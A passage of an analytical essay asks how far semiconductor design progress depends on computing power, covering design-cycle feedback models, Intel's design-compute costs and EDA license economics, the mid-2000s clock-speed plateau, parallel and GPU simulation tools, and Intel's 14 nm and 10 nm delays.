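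Harris can't be literally right about the 11 days, but his claim is more reasonable over a long period, because H can change. When Intel replaced hand-drawn circuits with automatic ones, it turned months of human work into computation, which faster machines could speed up. If plentiful compute encourages engineers to automate more of their work, its effect over ten years could be much larger than you would predict from the initial value of s. But such changes also take invention. Intel's automatic layout relied on years of research at Berkeley, which a delivery of future computers in sealed boxes would not have included.

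H can also fall for reasons that have little to do with compute. While Intel was designing the Pentium, basic training and some simple automation tripled its layout designers' productivity within weeks. More recently, Chen predicted in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that development could take a third as long as it does today. More compute alone could achieve that only if s were at least two thirds, but Chen also assumes that companies will get test chips back in days instead of months.

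### Closing the loop

So far, compute has been an external input to the model. To turn the model into a feedback loop, suppose that each new generation of chips goes into the computers used to design the next, so that C grows in proportion to N. The time spent waiting for simulation is then proportional to N^a/N, or N^(a−1).

If a is 1, the waiting time stays constant. Each design has twice as many transistors as the last and needs twice as much simulation, but the computers that run the simulation are also twice as powerful. Growth can then sustain itself at a steady exponential rate for as long as factories can make the chips. Harris described this situation.

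If a is above 1, the work grows faster than computer speed. With a at 1.5, the waiting time rises by 41% every time N doubles, so the 36-month cycle becomes 40 months after one doubling and 78 after five. Progress continues, but it is no longer exponential. If each doubling takes one design cycle, N eventually grows as the square of time when a is 1.5 and linearly when a is 2.

Companies can prevent this by spending more on computers or improving their software. If a is 1.5, these have to supply 41% more compute for every doubling of N, and if a is 2, they have to double it. Software can contribute a lot, as Intel found with the Pentium. Engineers had been using simulation to check the chip's circuits against its logic code, which took a great deal of compute. A new program compared the two mathematically instead and ran in a fraction of the time.

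If a is below 1, waiting time shrinks with each generation and the cycle length approaches H. Growth speeds up a little and then levels off at one doubling every H months. The loop can't produce explosive growth in this model unless something also keeps reducing H.

The assumption that C grows in proportion to N is probably too optimistic, because a simulator may not be able to use all the new transistors. If four times as many transistors made simulations only twice as fast, C would grow as the square root of N. Growth would then fade even if a were 1.

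In this model, the effect of a slowdown also depends on its cause. If Moore's law itself stops, engineers no longer get better computers, but their chips no longer get more complex either. W and C both stay constant, so the cycle remains at 36 months. The cycle lengthens to 45, 63 or 99 months only if designers are short of compute while factories can still fit more and more transistors on a chip.

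Even then, designers could limit the damage by making smaller chips than the factory allows. If a company froze its compute but accepted a 42-month design cycle instead of a 36-month one, it could still increase N by 67% with a at 1, or by 29% with a at 2. But engineers who couldn't have more transistors would probably try harder to get more out of the ones they had. Smaller chips would then save less simulation, because unusual designs can take more of it per transistor.

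### Better chips or earlier chips?

Intel's engineers used a program called TimberWolf to place the gates of the 386. They had plenty of time on an IBM mainframe, so they could keep trying different settings to find better layouts. The extra computing improved the chip but didn't necessarily get it finished sooner.

The 2011 ITRS roadmap suggests that a week of design time is worth about 1% of chip performance, assuming chips in general get faster at the pace people associate with Moore's law. By this rule, if engineers can use a smaller safety margin and make a chip 5% faster, that gain makes up for a delay of about five weeks. ITRS called the example simplistic, but it shows that looking only at cycle length can miss much of compute's effect on chip progress.

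Nobody seems to have measured how much whole-chip designs improve with more compute, but Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the effect of more compute in five other fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

| Field | Improvement associated with ten times the compute |
| --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 242 points of Elo rating |
| Go programs | 246 points of Elo rating |
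| Weather forecasts, three days ahead | a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Oil drilling by BP | success rate 43 percentage points higher |

Thompson and colleagues found that each doubling of compute adds a constant amount to performance. Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which doubling an input always multiplies the output by the same factor. A chess program, for example, gains about 73 points each time its compute doubles. Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing compute. Differences in compute accounted for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance.

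These are correlations, and better software usually arrived along with better hardware. The chess estimate has some independent support, because the team that built IBM's Deep Blue had planned its machine around an estimated gain of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study estimating that a modern chess program running on a 486 from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Deep Blue beat him several years later with vastly more compute. The protein estimate rests on only five programs.

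The pattern also depends partly on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so 242 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about four. If chess programs' performance is measured in odds instead, it follows a power law. Chips would raise the same problem, because "better" could mean higher clock speed, lower power consumption or fewer bugs.

If chip design follows the logarithmic pattern, a team that lost half its compute would lose only the improvement from its most recent doubling, so designs would get worse gradually as compute fell. But if compute stopped growing, this source of improvement would end, and designers would have to rely on better ideas and software.

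Chip designers might even fall behind if each generation is harder to design than the last. BP had a similar problem drilling for oil. Its success rate with a given amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year because it had already drilled the easier wells. On these figures, BP had to double its compute roughly every year to keep its success rate constant.

### A limit or a deadline

Weather forecasters have to publish on time, so they use faster computers to make forecasts more accurate, not to issue them earlier. If chipmakers also work to fixed deadlines, we can infer very little about s from a constant design cycle.

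Two companies might each take 36 months to design a chip, but engineers at the first spend one of those months waiting for computers, while engineers at the second spend 18. Both companies double their simulation work and their compute every generation, so both record a steady 36-month cycle. But if their compute were halved, the first would finish one month late and the second 18 months late.

Design cycles could stay the same length because compute limits them. The company already uses all the compute it can get, so the cycle can't be any shorter. Its length then stays the same only if compute grows at the same rate as the work. This would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated, but the feedback loop links them when a is close to 1.

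Or the company picks a date and adjusts everything else to meet it, including team size, the number of computers, the amount of reuse and the number of tests. That would explain the steady cycle length without a coincidence, whether s is large or small.

There is direct evidence that companies plan this way. During the design of the 386, Albert Yu, the head of Intel's microprocessor division, argued that Intel needed to keep to a "two year beat" and could do so only with new tools. GlobalSpec's *Microprocessor Design*, an introduction to a textbook chapter, likewise describes engineers working to "an unforgiving schedule", because most processors are sold for only a short time.

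The industry's planners even built a constant cycle into their arithmetic. The 2007 edition of the ITRS roadmap, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) has posted online, contains a formula for how much of a chip's logic engineers would have to reuse:

reuse after n years = 1 − (1 − r) × ((1 + p)/(1 + c))^n

Here r is the initial share of reused logic, p is the yearly growth in designers' productivity without reuse, and c is the yearly growth in complexity. The formula holds staff size and design cycle length constant, so reuse has to make up the difference between p and c. The roadmap called for reuse to rise from 35% in 2007 to 58% in 2022, which implies that productivity without reuse would fall behind complexity by about 3% a year. These figures were only targets, but they show that the planners treated the schedule as fixed and reuse as adjustable.

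However, companies don't fully control whether they meet the schedules they choose. Despite Yu's two-year beat, Intel launched the 386, 486 and Pentium four years apart. Most projects still run late, and sometimes the product is also worse than planned. MicroDesign Resources (1997), the publisher of a newsletter on processors, recalled that the SuperSparc processor had been 12 to 18 months late by some estimates. Early projections had put its clock rate as high as 80 MHz, but the first chips ran at 36 MHz.

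On balance, the deadline better explains why cycles stayed so similar in length. It fits what Intel's managers and the industry's planners said they were doing, and it explains why staffing and reuse grew along with compute. The loop could still be strong, because a company may be able to meet its deadlines only if compute keeps getting cheaper.

An unexpected change in compute would be a better test of what sets the length of design cycles than decades of steady growth. A company whose computers suddenly became twice as fast would release its chips earlier if compute had been holding it back. If it was working to a fixed date, it would save money or run more tests. Nvidia plans to do more validation on its Vera processors, which suggests it is working to a date.

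## What does design computing cost, and what if it stopped getting cheaper?

A company that works to fixed deadlines can make up for slow computers by buying more of them, if it can afford them. In 2008 Yudkowsky supposed that Intel's computing bill was small compared with salaries and factories, and that it would remain insignificant even if Intel had to use old machines. Intel has since published detailed accounts of its design computing. The bill is small, but only because each unit of compute became about 26 times cheaper while Intel's engineers came to use 35 times as much.

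### Thirty-five times the compute for a third more money

Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's engineers were running more than 308 million design jobs a week in 2025, or about 500 a second, up from 273 million a week in January 2024 (Intel, 2024). The capacity of Intel's design computers, which the company measures by how much typical design work they complete, grew 51-fold between 2009 and 2024, or 30% a year.

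The table shows how cost and capacity changed from 2010, when Intel's cost figures begin. Each series is scaled so that 2010 equals 100.

| Year | Capacity | Cost per unit of capacity | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2017 | 834 | 13 | 107 |
| 2022 | 2,502 | 8 | 210 |
| 2024 | 3,527 | 4 | 133 |

The costs cover servers, storage, networks, buildings, system software and the staff who run them. Servers made up 35.5% of the total in 2024. Krishnapura and colleagues don't list EDA software licenses among these costs, although Intel spends more on licenses than on servers.

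Very little of the growth came from faster processors. Between 2010 and 2024 the number of processor cores in Intel's design computers rose from about 310,000 to 5.9 million, a factor of 19, while the work done per core less than doubled. So Intel did roughly what Yudkowsky said it would do, by using more processors when it couldn't get much faster ones. It could afford them because the cost per core fell by about 93%.

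### The same work at old prices

If the cost per unit had stayed at its 2010 level, Intel's 2024 capacity would have cost about 26 times what Intel paid. Whether Intel could have afforded that depends on the actual dollar amount, which it doesn't publish. Its IT budget gives a rough upper limit on that amount, because it also covers office systems and employees' laptops. Intel spent 1.6% of its revenue on IT in 2024. Revenue that year was about $53 billion, since Intel (2026) reported $52.9 billion for 2025 and no growth from the year before. The IT budget was therefore about $850 million.

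Intel spent about $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024. Even if design computing had taken up Intel's whole IT budget, it would have equaled only 5% of that spending. Half of the IT budget is a more reasonable guess, because although more than 90% of Intel's servers do design work, IT departments spend a lot on things other than servers.

The next table shows what the 2024 work would have cost at older prices under different guesses, and gives each cost as a percentage of the 2024 research budget.

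| Design computing's share of the IT budget | Actual 2024 bill | At 2014 unit cost | At 2010 unit cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $0.85 billion (5%) | $6.0 billion (36%) | $22.5 billion (136%) |
| Half | $0.43 billion (3%) | $3.0 billion (18%) | $11.3 billion (68%) |
| A quarter | $0.21 billion (1%) | $1.5 billion (9%) | $5.6 billion (34%) |

The 2014 column is close to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about engineers with ten-year-old computers. He assumed that ten years of progress multiplied compute by 100, but at Intel the cost of a unit of design computing fell only sevenfold between 2014 and 2024. A company with Intel's budget could pay seven times as much for computing, though it would notice the extra $2.6 billion a year. At 2010 prices, the bill would be significant.

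### Would Intel have bought so much?

Those bills are too high as estimates of what a halt in computing progress would have cost Intel, partly because some of the fall in unit cost came from better management. Intel now upgrades servers by replacing only the processor and memory, which costs at least 44% less than buying new machines. Better software and local storage also let engineers run up to 49% more jobs on the same capacity. Intel could have made at least some of these improvements with old processors.

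Cloud prices help separate the two effects. Krishnapura and colleagues estimate that between 2010 and 2024, renting the same capacity from a public cloud became about 10 times cheaper, while running it in Intel's own data centers became 26 times cheaper. If cloud prices are a fair guide to the cost of compute in general, the remaining factor of 2.7 comes from advantages particular to Intel, which could include its management and its access to its own processors at cost. Cloud prices are an imperfect guide because they also reflect the provider's profit margin.

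Intel would also have bought less compute if compute had stayed expensive, and the company's history gives some idea of how much less. From 2010 to 2017, the cost per unit fell by 25% a year and capacity grew by 35% a year. From 2017 to 2022, the cost fell by only 8% a year, which would have let Intel expand capacity by about 9% a year on a constant budget. Intel actually expanded it by 25% a year by nearly doubling its spending over the period.

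So when the price of compute began to fall more slowly, Intel mostly paid the difference. Extrapolating from these two periods suggests that if the price had stayed constant, capacity would have grown by about 20% a year. Over 14 years it would have grown 13-fold instead of 35-fold, and the 2024 bill would have been about ten times what it actually was.

This estimate is very rough. Intel was also losing its lead in manufacturing between 2017 and 2022 and may have needed more computing for other reasons. The next two years don't fit the pattern. The cost per unit fell by a third each year, but capacity growth slowed to 19% a year and Intel cut its spending by 37% over the two years.

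With both adjustments, Intel would have ended up with a little under 60% of the capacity it actually had, at five to six times the cost. If design computing is half of the IT budget, the bill would have been about $2.4 billion, or 14% of research spending. Intel could have survived this, but the extra $1.9 billion would have had to come from profits or other research, and the engineers would still have had much less compute.

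If computing stopped getting cheaper now, the effect would take several years to become serious. Krishnapura and colleagues expect capacity needs to keep growing by 30 to 40% a year. At 30% growth and constant prices, a bill of $0.43 billion would reach about $1.6 billion after five years and $5.9 billion after ten. At 20% growth, it would reach $2.6 billion after ten years.

### Why free computers can be too expensive

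Chip design software is expensive, which makes slow computers a worse bargain than they look. Intel typically spends about $4 on software licenses for every $1 it spends on servers, according to Achuthan's *Optimizing Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Cost*. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, says licenses cost many chip companies 5 to 10 times as much as IT infrastructure, though it notes that large companies often negotiate special terms.

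If design computing took half of Intel's IT budget in 2024, its servers would have cost about $150 million, which would put its licenses at about $600 million. That license figure is plausible for a large chipmaker. Synopsys's *Segment Disclosure* (2025) mentions an unnamed customer that provided 12.6% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2024, or about $770 million, although some of that may have been for ready-made circuit blocks.

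A job typically occupies a license for as long as it runs. Suppose a fast server costs $1 and the licenses for its jobs cost $4, for a total of $5. On machines half as fast, each job would hold its license twice as long, so the same work would need $8 worth of licenses. Even if the slow machines were free, using them would cost more than buying the fast server and its licenses. A free machine would be worth using only if it were at least 80% as fast, because at that speed the licenses alone would cost $5.

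This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's plan to link many 1998 computers into a cluster, because a 1998 processor was many times slower than a 2008 one. It would be a smaller problem today, because the average core in Intel's design computers did only about 19% more work in 2024 than in 2014, so jobs on the older cores would tie up licenses for only a little longer. But spending more money can't remove every limit, because EDA jobs rarely benefit from more than 32 threads, according to Intel.

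License fees are not a physical limit either, because software costs almost nothing to copy and its sellers charge what customers are willing to pay. If every chipmaker had slower computers, Synopsys and its competitors would probably have to charge less for each hour of use. They have some room to cut prices, since Synopsys reported an adjusted operating margin of 39% on design automation in fiscal 2024. SemiAnalysis writes that large chipmakers already negotiate company-wide agreements covering thousands of users. If such an agreement has a fixed fee, running a job for longer might add nothing to the license bill.

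License costs also weaken some earlier evidence that engineers wait for single jobs. Intel's preference for fewer but faster cores in urgent work is a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because jobs on faster cores finish sooner and need their licenses for less time. Each core is 14% faster, but a server with more, slower cores can do up to 75% more simulation. If the two servers cost the same and licenses cost four times as much as servers, the faster cores make a given amount of work only about 5% more expensive. If licenses cost more than about six times as much as servers, the faster cores are cheaper, even when nobody is waiting.

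### Companies without Intel's data centers

Other chipmakers publish much less about their spending, but cloud prices give some idea of what compute costs a small company that has to rent it. By Krishnapura and colleagues' estimate, renting capacity in the cloud cost about five times as much per unit in 2024 as running it in Intel's data centers. Cloud prices had also stopped falling quickly long before. Between 2013 and 2023, the estimated cloud cost of Intel's design work fell by only about a third. Companies that rented their computers during that decade had a mild version of the slowdown this thought experiment is about. IBM describes the cost of computers, software and expertise as a significant barrier for startups and small businesses that want to design chips. (Like AWS, it sells cloud computing to them.)

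In an example from AWS, the chip design company Alphawave reported that using AWS shortened its tapeout schedule by almost a month and a half, while cloud computing made up only 5% of the project's cost. Doubling the price of compute would have made the project 5% more expensive, and a tenfold increase would have made it 45% more expensive. A company could easily absorb the 5% increase to finish that much sooner, but might have to give up the project if it cost 45% more.

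Alphawave's experience suggests that part of its schedule depended on compute, but the account is a customer success story chosen by AWS, the seller, and doesn't say how long the whole project took. Intel's IT department lists a 19-week reduction in design cycles before first silicon among its 2024 results, but doesn't give the original length or the cause. Both companies may also have changed their methods when they changed their computers.

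### Eighteen times as much research

Compute is only one of the inputs that chipmakers have increased to sustain Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as much total research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

To get this figure, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers", or how many people the money could have hired. A company that spends $1 million when the average income is $100,000 counts as ten effective researchers, even if $300,000 of that went to computers.

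Bloom and colleagues measured research output by the growth rate of transistor counts, which they took to be a constant 35% a year. They defined research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. That number rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

The factor depends on which spending counts as semiconductor research. A narrow definition, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, gives a factor of 8. The broadest gives 26. The factor for Intel alone is 347, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Effort grew a great deal under every definition, which supports Yudkowsky's picture of engineers working harder and harder to overcome growing difficulties.

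But Tyler's objection applies here too, because the engineers had better computers every year. Bloom and colleagues count the money spent on computers, not the amount of calculation it buys. Between 2010 and 2024, Intel's spending on design computing rose by 33%, and would have risen less if divided by wages, but the engineers got 35 times as much computing. Bloom and colleagues would therefore count the benefit of cheaper computing as higher research productivity, not as greater effort.

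The measure therefore includes the effect of cheaper design computing, so measured productivity fell less than it otherwise would have. Bloom and colleagues make the same point about useful ideas from other fields, which would also raise measured productivity. If compute had stayed expensive, chipmakers would have needed more than 18 times the effort to keep up the pace.

We can estimate the size of this effect from Intel's budget. If design computing were half of Intel's IT budget, it would take $2.60 of every $100 of research spending. Intel's cost per unit of computing fell by an average of 21% a year, so computing that cost $2.60 one year would cost $2.05 the next. For the same $2.60, Intel could then buy about 70 cents' worth of extra computing, measured at the old price. That is equivalent to 0.7% more research for the same money each year, or 1.4% if design computing takes the whole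 IT budget. Without this gain, research productivity would have fallen by about 7.5 to 8% a year instead of 6.8%.

That is a modest contribution, but the estimate may be too low for the period Bloom and colleagues studied. Before 2005, processors were getting faster as well as cheaper, and nobody seems to have published what share of research spending went on computers then. The estimate also leaves out other benefits of compute, such as the new design methods Intel's engineers could develop once they had machines powerful enough to run them.

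The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength. A sensible company keeps buying compute until another dollar spent on it does no more good than another dollar spent on engineers. If compute takes 2.6% of research spending, 1% more compute is worth about as much to Intel as 0.026% more research spending. Including the licenses needed to use the extra machines raises this to about 0.06%. If progress grows in proportion to research spending, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is about 0.03 to 0.06. The upper end matches the example of a weak loop, in which halving compute stretches a 24-month generation to 25 months.

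This applies only to small changes, and it measures what compute is worth to Intel, which isn't quite the same as its effect on transistor counts. Compute's share of research spending would also rise if its price stopped falling, because Intel has tended to pay more rather than do without. In the adjusted estimate for 2024, design computing is about 13% of an enlarged research budget, even without licenses. By the same reasoning, the elasticity would be at least 0.13, so the loop would strengthen the longer compute stayed expensive.

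## What happened when processor speeds stopped rising?

Four events have partly tested how much chip progress depends on compute, though none is a clean experiment because something besides compute changed each time. Single processors began to improve much more slowly in the mid-2000s. Intel fell behind TSMC in the 2010s even though it kept adding computers. The US government restricted the software, chips and machines that Chinese chipmakers can buy. In 2026, memory and servers became scarce.

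### The plateau

Between the 386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, clock rates rose about 200-fold. According to *CPU DB*, an article about a Stanford database of 790 processors, faster transistors alone would have brought processors to only about 500 MHz. Designers got much of the rest by splitting the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, going from two in the 386 to more than 30 in the later Pentium 4s. This approach used a lot of power, and by 2005 the power per unit of chip area had grown more than 32-fold. In May 2004 Intel canceled a single-core project to concentrate on chips with several cores.

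A processor can still get faster at a constant clock rate by doing more work at each tick. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) uses 5,052 results of a standard benchmark to estimate how much faster processors became, leaving out the tests that benefited most from being spread over several cores. Mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, but only 4.6 times as fast in the next eight years, or 21% a year. The trend line was drawn by eye, and *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004) gives a lower figure of 41% a year for 1996 to 2004. On either figure, growth roughly halved after 2004, and it slowed further to about 4% a year between 2015 and 2018.

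| | Before the plateau | After it began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock rate | rose 29% a year (1996–2004) | 3.2 GHz in 2004, 3.1 GHz in 2010 |
| Speed of a single thread | 28-fold in eight years | 4.6-fold in eight years |
| New process nodes | every two to three years | about every two years |
| Transistors on Intel desktop processors | doubled every 2.1 years (1985–2000) | doubled every 2.9 years (2004–2014) |

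The last row compares a 2004 Pentium 4, which had about 125 million transistors, with a 2014 Core i7, which had about 1.4 billion. Semiconductor Engineering notes that the newer chip's clock was only marginally faster. The largest processors kept up with Moore's law, although this row looks like a slowdown. AMD's Epyc, released in 2017, has 19 billion transistors on four dies, according to *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the count doubled every 1.9 years on average.

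*CPU DB* found that after 2005 the average transistor took up about twice as much area, relative to the smallest features the node could print, which is one sign that designers were using silicon less efficiently. The article suggests stricter printing rules, sturdier circuits and a smaller share of densely packed memory as likely reasons. Harris expected a company short of compute to design more conservatively, so the sturdier circuits could be a result of the feedback loop, but the article offers no evidence of that.

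### What should have happened if single processors mattered most

The model of the design cycle gives a rough prediction for the 36-month project in which engineers spend nine months waiting for computers, assuming all of this waiting is for jobs that run on a single core. Between 2004 and 2012, Moore's law would have multiplied the transistors by 16, while single cores became 4.6 times as fast. If the work grew in proportion to the transistors, the waiting would have grown 3.5-fold, to 31 months, and the whole cycle to 58 months. If engineers had been waiting for 99% of the schedule, as Harris's claim implies, the cycle would have exceeded ten years. Even with the 12% share that Foster's survey suggests, it would have reached 47 months.

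New nodes arrived slightly faster than before, nowhere near as slowly as the ten-year cycle would imply, and Intel was usually among the first to sell chips made on them. In *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities*, Bahar, Jones and colleagues (2020) summarized discussions among chip designers and software researchers, mostly from the early 2010s. They wrote that demand for new products had led to "drastically shorter design cycles". They gave no figures, but they would be unlikely to write this if cycles had been lengthening towards five years.

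So chip progress did not depend closely on the speed of single processors. It may still have depended on compute, because chipmakers kept getting more of it by buying more machines and using design tools that software companies had rewritten to run on several cores at once.

Designers also began filling chips with several simpler cores, which Harris had said a company short of compute would do. The main reason was power, which explains the change without a shortage of compute. But copying a core takes little extra design work, so the simulation work may have grown more slowly than the transistor count. In that case, the test was milder than the figures above suggest.

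### Rewriting the design tools

Chipmakers had been running separate tests on separate machines for years, which required no new software. The hard part was making one long job finish sooner.

*Parallelizing CAD* (2008) argued that design software had to run efficiently on parallel processors, and that adapting each program separately would give poor results. It proposed identifying computational patterns shared by many tools and building common frameworks for them. Tool vendors mostly adapted their existing programs instead. Synopsys began a multi-core initiative in March 2008, and Mentor Graphics (2008) announced a parallel version of its layout software that October.

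| Task | Cores | Gain announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing analysis (2008) | 8 | up to 7 times as fast |
| Fixing timing problems in a layout (2008) | 8 | up to 4 times |
| Timing analysis, another company's tool (2009) | several | up to 2 times |
| Complete layout, from gates to finished shapes (2010) | 4 | about 2 times |
| Logic simulation (2017) | a multi-core server | 3 times on average |

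These are the sellers' own figures, and several describe the best case. A chipmaker in 2008 might have gained less, because its pool of machines still included many with a single core. Synopsys warned that when the pool was busy, engineers could lose more time waiting for a free multi-core machine than they saved by using it. The company therefore let its timing software use idle cores on any machine.

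At a 2010 workshop, tool developers argued about how much more speed they could get from parallel programming. Goering (2010), in *EDA Workshop Debate Erupts Over Parallel Programming*, reports that Patrick Groeneveld, chief technologist at Magma Design Automation, called parallelism the last thing he looked at when a program was too slow. By Amdahl's law, splitting half of a program's work among processors can at most double its speed. Groeneveld thought the program would actually run at closer to 0.8 times its original speed, because coordinating the processors also takes time.

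He also had practical objections. Two processors may try to change the same data at once, and the locks that prevent this slow both down. Dividing a chip design into pieces can work for some tasks, but it gives bad results in synthesis and optimization, where a change in one piece affects the others. Engineers also want a program to give the same answer every time, which limits how freely the processors can work.

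Patrick Madden, an academic at Binghamton, was even more skeptical. He described a conference paper that reported a 100-fold gain from a parallel algorithm, although an old single-processor algorithm solved the same problem faster. Tom Spyrou of Cadence was more hopeful. His team had doubled the speed of a complete layout flow on four cores by adapting old code, though he expected programs for 128 cores to need rewriting from scratch.

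### Why logic simulation resisted

Logic simulation was among the hardest tasks to split across cores, and many simulators still ran best on one. *Manticore* (Emami, Pourghannad and colleagues, 2023) attributes this difficulty to the way designers make chips fast. A high clock rate leaves time for only a few gates between ticks, so a simulator's work for each tick consists of a huge number of tiny tasks, which take a lot of time to coordinate.

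In 2024, Emami and colleagues measured how much the coordination slows a simulation. They simulated independent random-number generators, so the processors exchanged no data and only had to wait for each other at every simulated tick. They gave each thread the same amount of work and increased the number of threads from 1 to 56. With perfect coordination, the speed would have stayed constant, but with small tasks it fell by more than 75%. They concluded that an ordinary server needs hundreds of thousands of instructions per thread in each simulated tick to make the waiting time negligible.

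Commercial parallel simulators took a long time to arrive. The start-up Rocketick began work on one around 2008, first on GPUs and then on ordinary multi-core processors (McLellan 2016, *What Is RocketSim?*). Most of the larger design-software companies had tried to build their own, but Payne (2017) writes in *Making Functional Simulation Faster with a Parallel Approach* that the early ones gained too little from extra cores to become viable products. Cadence bought Rocketick in 2016. The next year, more than a decade after clock rates had leveled off, Cadence (2017) announced what it called the first production-ready parallel simulator. It ran three times as fast on designs written as code and ten times as fast on simulations of the circuits used for factory testing.

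Slow simulation could delay a chip. Payne recalls working on a graphics chip at Intel whose simulations took so long that the team shrank the simulated display to 32 by 32 pixels. When the first chips came back from the factory, 32 by 32 was the only display size that worked, and Intel had to make a corrected version. The story supports Harris in one respect, because faster computers would probably have saved the team a manufacturing run. But it is also another case of a team testing less when compute was short.

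### What GPUs have changed

A GPU works best when thousands of threads carry out the same instruction on different data, so it suits some design tasks far better than others.

GPUs have made circuit simulation much faster. Each time step still has to follow the previous one, but a GPU can run parts of the large calculation within each step in parallel. *Accelerating Product Design from Silicon to Systems with Synopsys Tools* (Gooch, 2026) reports that GPUs cut one analog simulation from 40 days on ordinary processors to 5 days, and a simulation of high-bandwidth memory from 29 days to 44 hours. The largest speedup Synopsys (2026) reports for this software is 18-fold. Synopsys (2025) had projected up to 30-fold on a newer GPU system.

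These examples are the best evidence here that computers still slow some engineers down. A team that needs the result of a 40-day simulation before it can finish a circuit would save five weeks. However, Synopsys chose the examples and doesn't say whether anyone's schedule depended on the simulations or how many ordinary processors it used for comparison.

Logic simulation is a worse fit because different parts of a circuit do different things and most are idle at any moment. A former simulator developer writes in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EDA Needs To Change* that many companies have spent heavily on faster simulation with disappointing results, and blames the randomness of activity in a design.

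*GEM*, a simulator from Nvidia and Peking University, avoids part of this problem. It translates the whole circuit into one simple kind of gate, so that every thread can run the same small program. It also duplicates some of the logic, so that threads can compute a shared value themselves instead of waiting for it. Too much duplication would cancel the gain. According to *Emulator-Like Simulation Acceleration on GPUs* (Murphy, 2025), an earlier method would have added more than 200% to the work when splitting a circuit into just over 200 parts, while GEM's method adds less than 3% for a circuit of 500,000 gates.

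GEM ran 20 times as fast as a commercial simulator running on one processor core for a smaller design with 670,000 gates, but only 2.5 times as fast for the largest design, with 5.5 million gates. Chipmakers most need faster simulation for their biggest designs, and a leading chip is much larger than either of these. GEM also can't yet use several GPUs at once or represent unknown signal values, which commercial simulators can.

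GPUs work better when engineers have many tests to run on the same design. RTLflow, a simulator by Lin, Ren and Zhang, ran 65,536 tests at once on a single GPU, 40 times as fast as 80 threads on ordinary processors. But storing a copy of the design's state for every test takes a lot of memory. *CCSS* also notes that GPU simulators can be up to ten times slower than Verilator on work poorly suited to GPUs.

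Layout is somewhere in between. *EDAGoat* (2026) reports that GPUs now shorten synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis, even though much of this work is irregular. For example, a wire that joins two points takes less time to route than one that joins hundreds, so some threads finish early and sit idle.

Better software can also speed up simulation without GPUs. GSIM, a simulator that Chen and colleagues wrote for ordinary processors, simulated a test on a small processor called Rocket almost 20 times as fast as Verilator did. At the rate single processors improved between 2004 and 2012, the same gain from hardware would have taken about 16 years.

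### Was Harris right about serial speed?

Harris first argued that Intel generally could not use more processors in place of faster ones, then withdrew much of that claim. His original argument holds for long logic simulations, which parallel software sped up about threefold in over a decade. He was wrong about mask correction and large batches of tests, which are easy to split across processors, and too pessimistic about circuit simulation, although the big gains there came long after 2008 and needed GPUs.

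Parallel software didn't have to improve at exactly the rate needed to replace the missing clock speed, a match the 2012 critic thought too great a coincidence. In the example above, the tools needed to become 3.5 times as fast over eight years to keep the waiting time at nine months. If they had become only twice as fast, the 36-month cycle would have grown to 43 months, and if they had become four times as fast, it would have shrunk to 35. With the 12% share from Foster's survey, the range is 35 to 39 months. Most projects ran late anyway, so nobody would have noticed a difference of that size in the industry's record. Teams could also make up a shortfall with emulators, better algorithms or less testing.

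The record also supports the defender's explanation of why nobody had rewritten the tools twenty years earlier. In the 1980s and 1990s, a customer could double the speed of almost any program by waiting 18 to 20 months and buying a new computer. Electronic Design's *Static Timing Analyzer Goes Multicore And Distributed* reports that tool companies watch which servers their customers buy, and in the late 2000s customers were moving to processors with four cores. Both sides of the 2012 argument were therefore partly right. The critic was right that single processors set no hard limit, but the reason was that engineers responded to the plateau, not that computing didn't matter.

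Bahar and colleagues give another reason to doubt that compute was the tightest limit. They found that chip designers sometimes left out optimizations their tools already offered, even very fast ones, because any change late in a project might introduce errors. Such a team is short of time and confidence, and faster computers would help only if it used them for more checking.

### Intel's late nodes

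In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that if Intel depended on the speed of single processors, Moore's law should slow within five or ten years. Intel's manufacturing delays roughly matched that schedule. Its 14 nm node was delayed in 2013, and 10 nm, once due around 2016, didn't reach large-scale production until 2019. If a lack of compute had caused these delays, they would be strong evidence for the feedback loop.

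Intel gave other reasons for its delays. In October 2013 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed a delay at 14 nm on too many defects. When he postponed 10 nm again in April 2018, he said yields, the share of working chips, were improving too slowly. At 10 nm Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area as at 14 nm. Without EUV machines, it had to print some layers in four, five or six passes. His successor, Bob Swan, said in 2019 that Intel had set a more aggressive target just when the work was getting harder. Outside analysts largely agreed, and also pointed to new techniques, such as cobalt wiring, that Intel introduced at the same node.

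Neither chief executive blamed a shortage of computing. A shortage is unlikely, because Intel's computing capacity for both chip design and mask correction was growing rapidly in the years when the two nodes went wrong.

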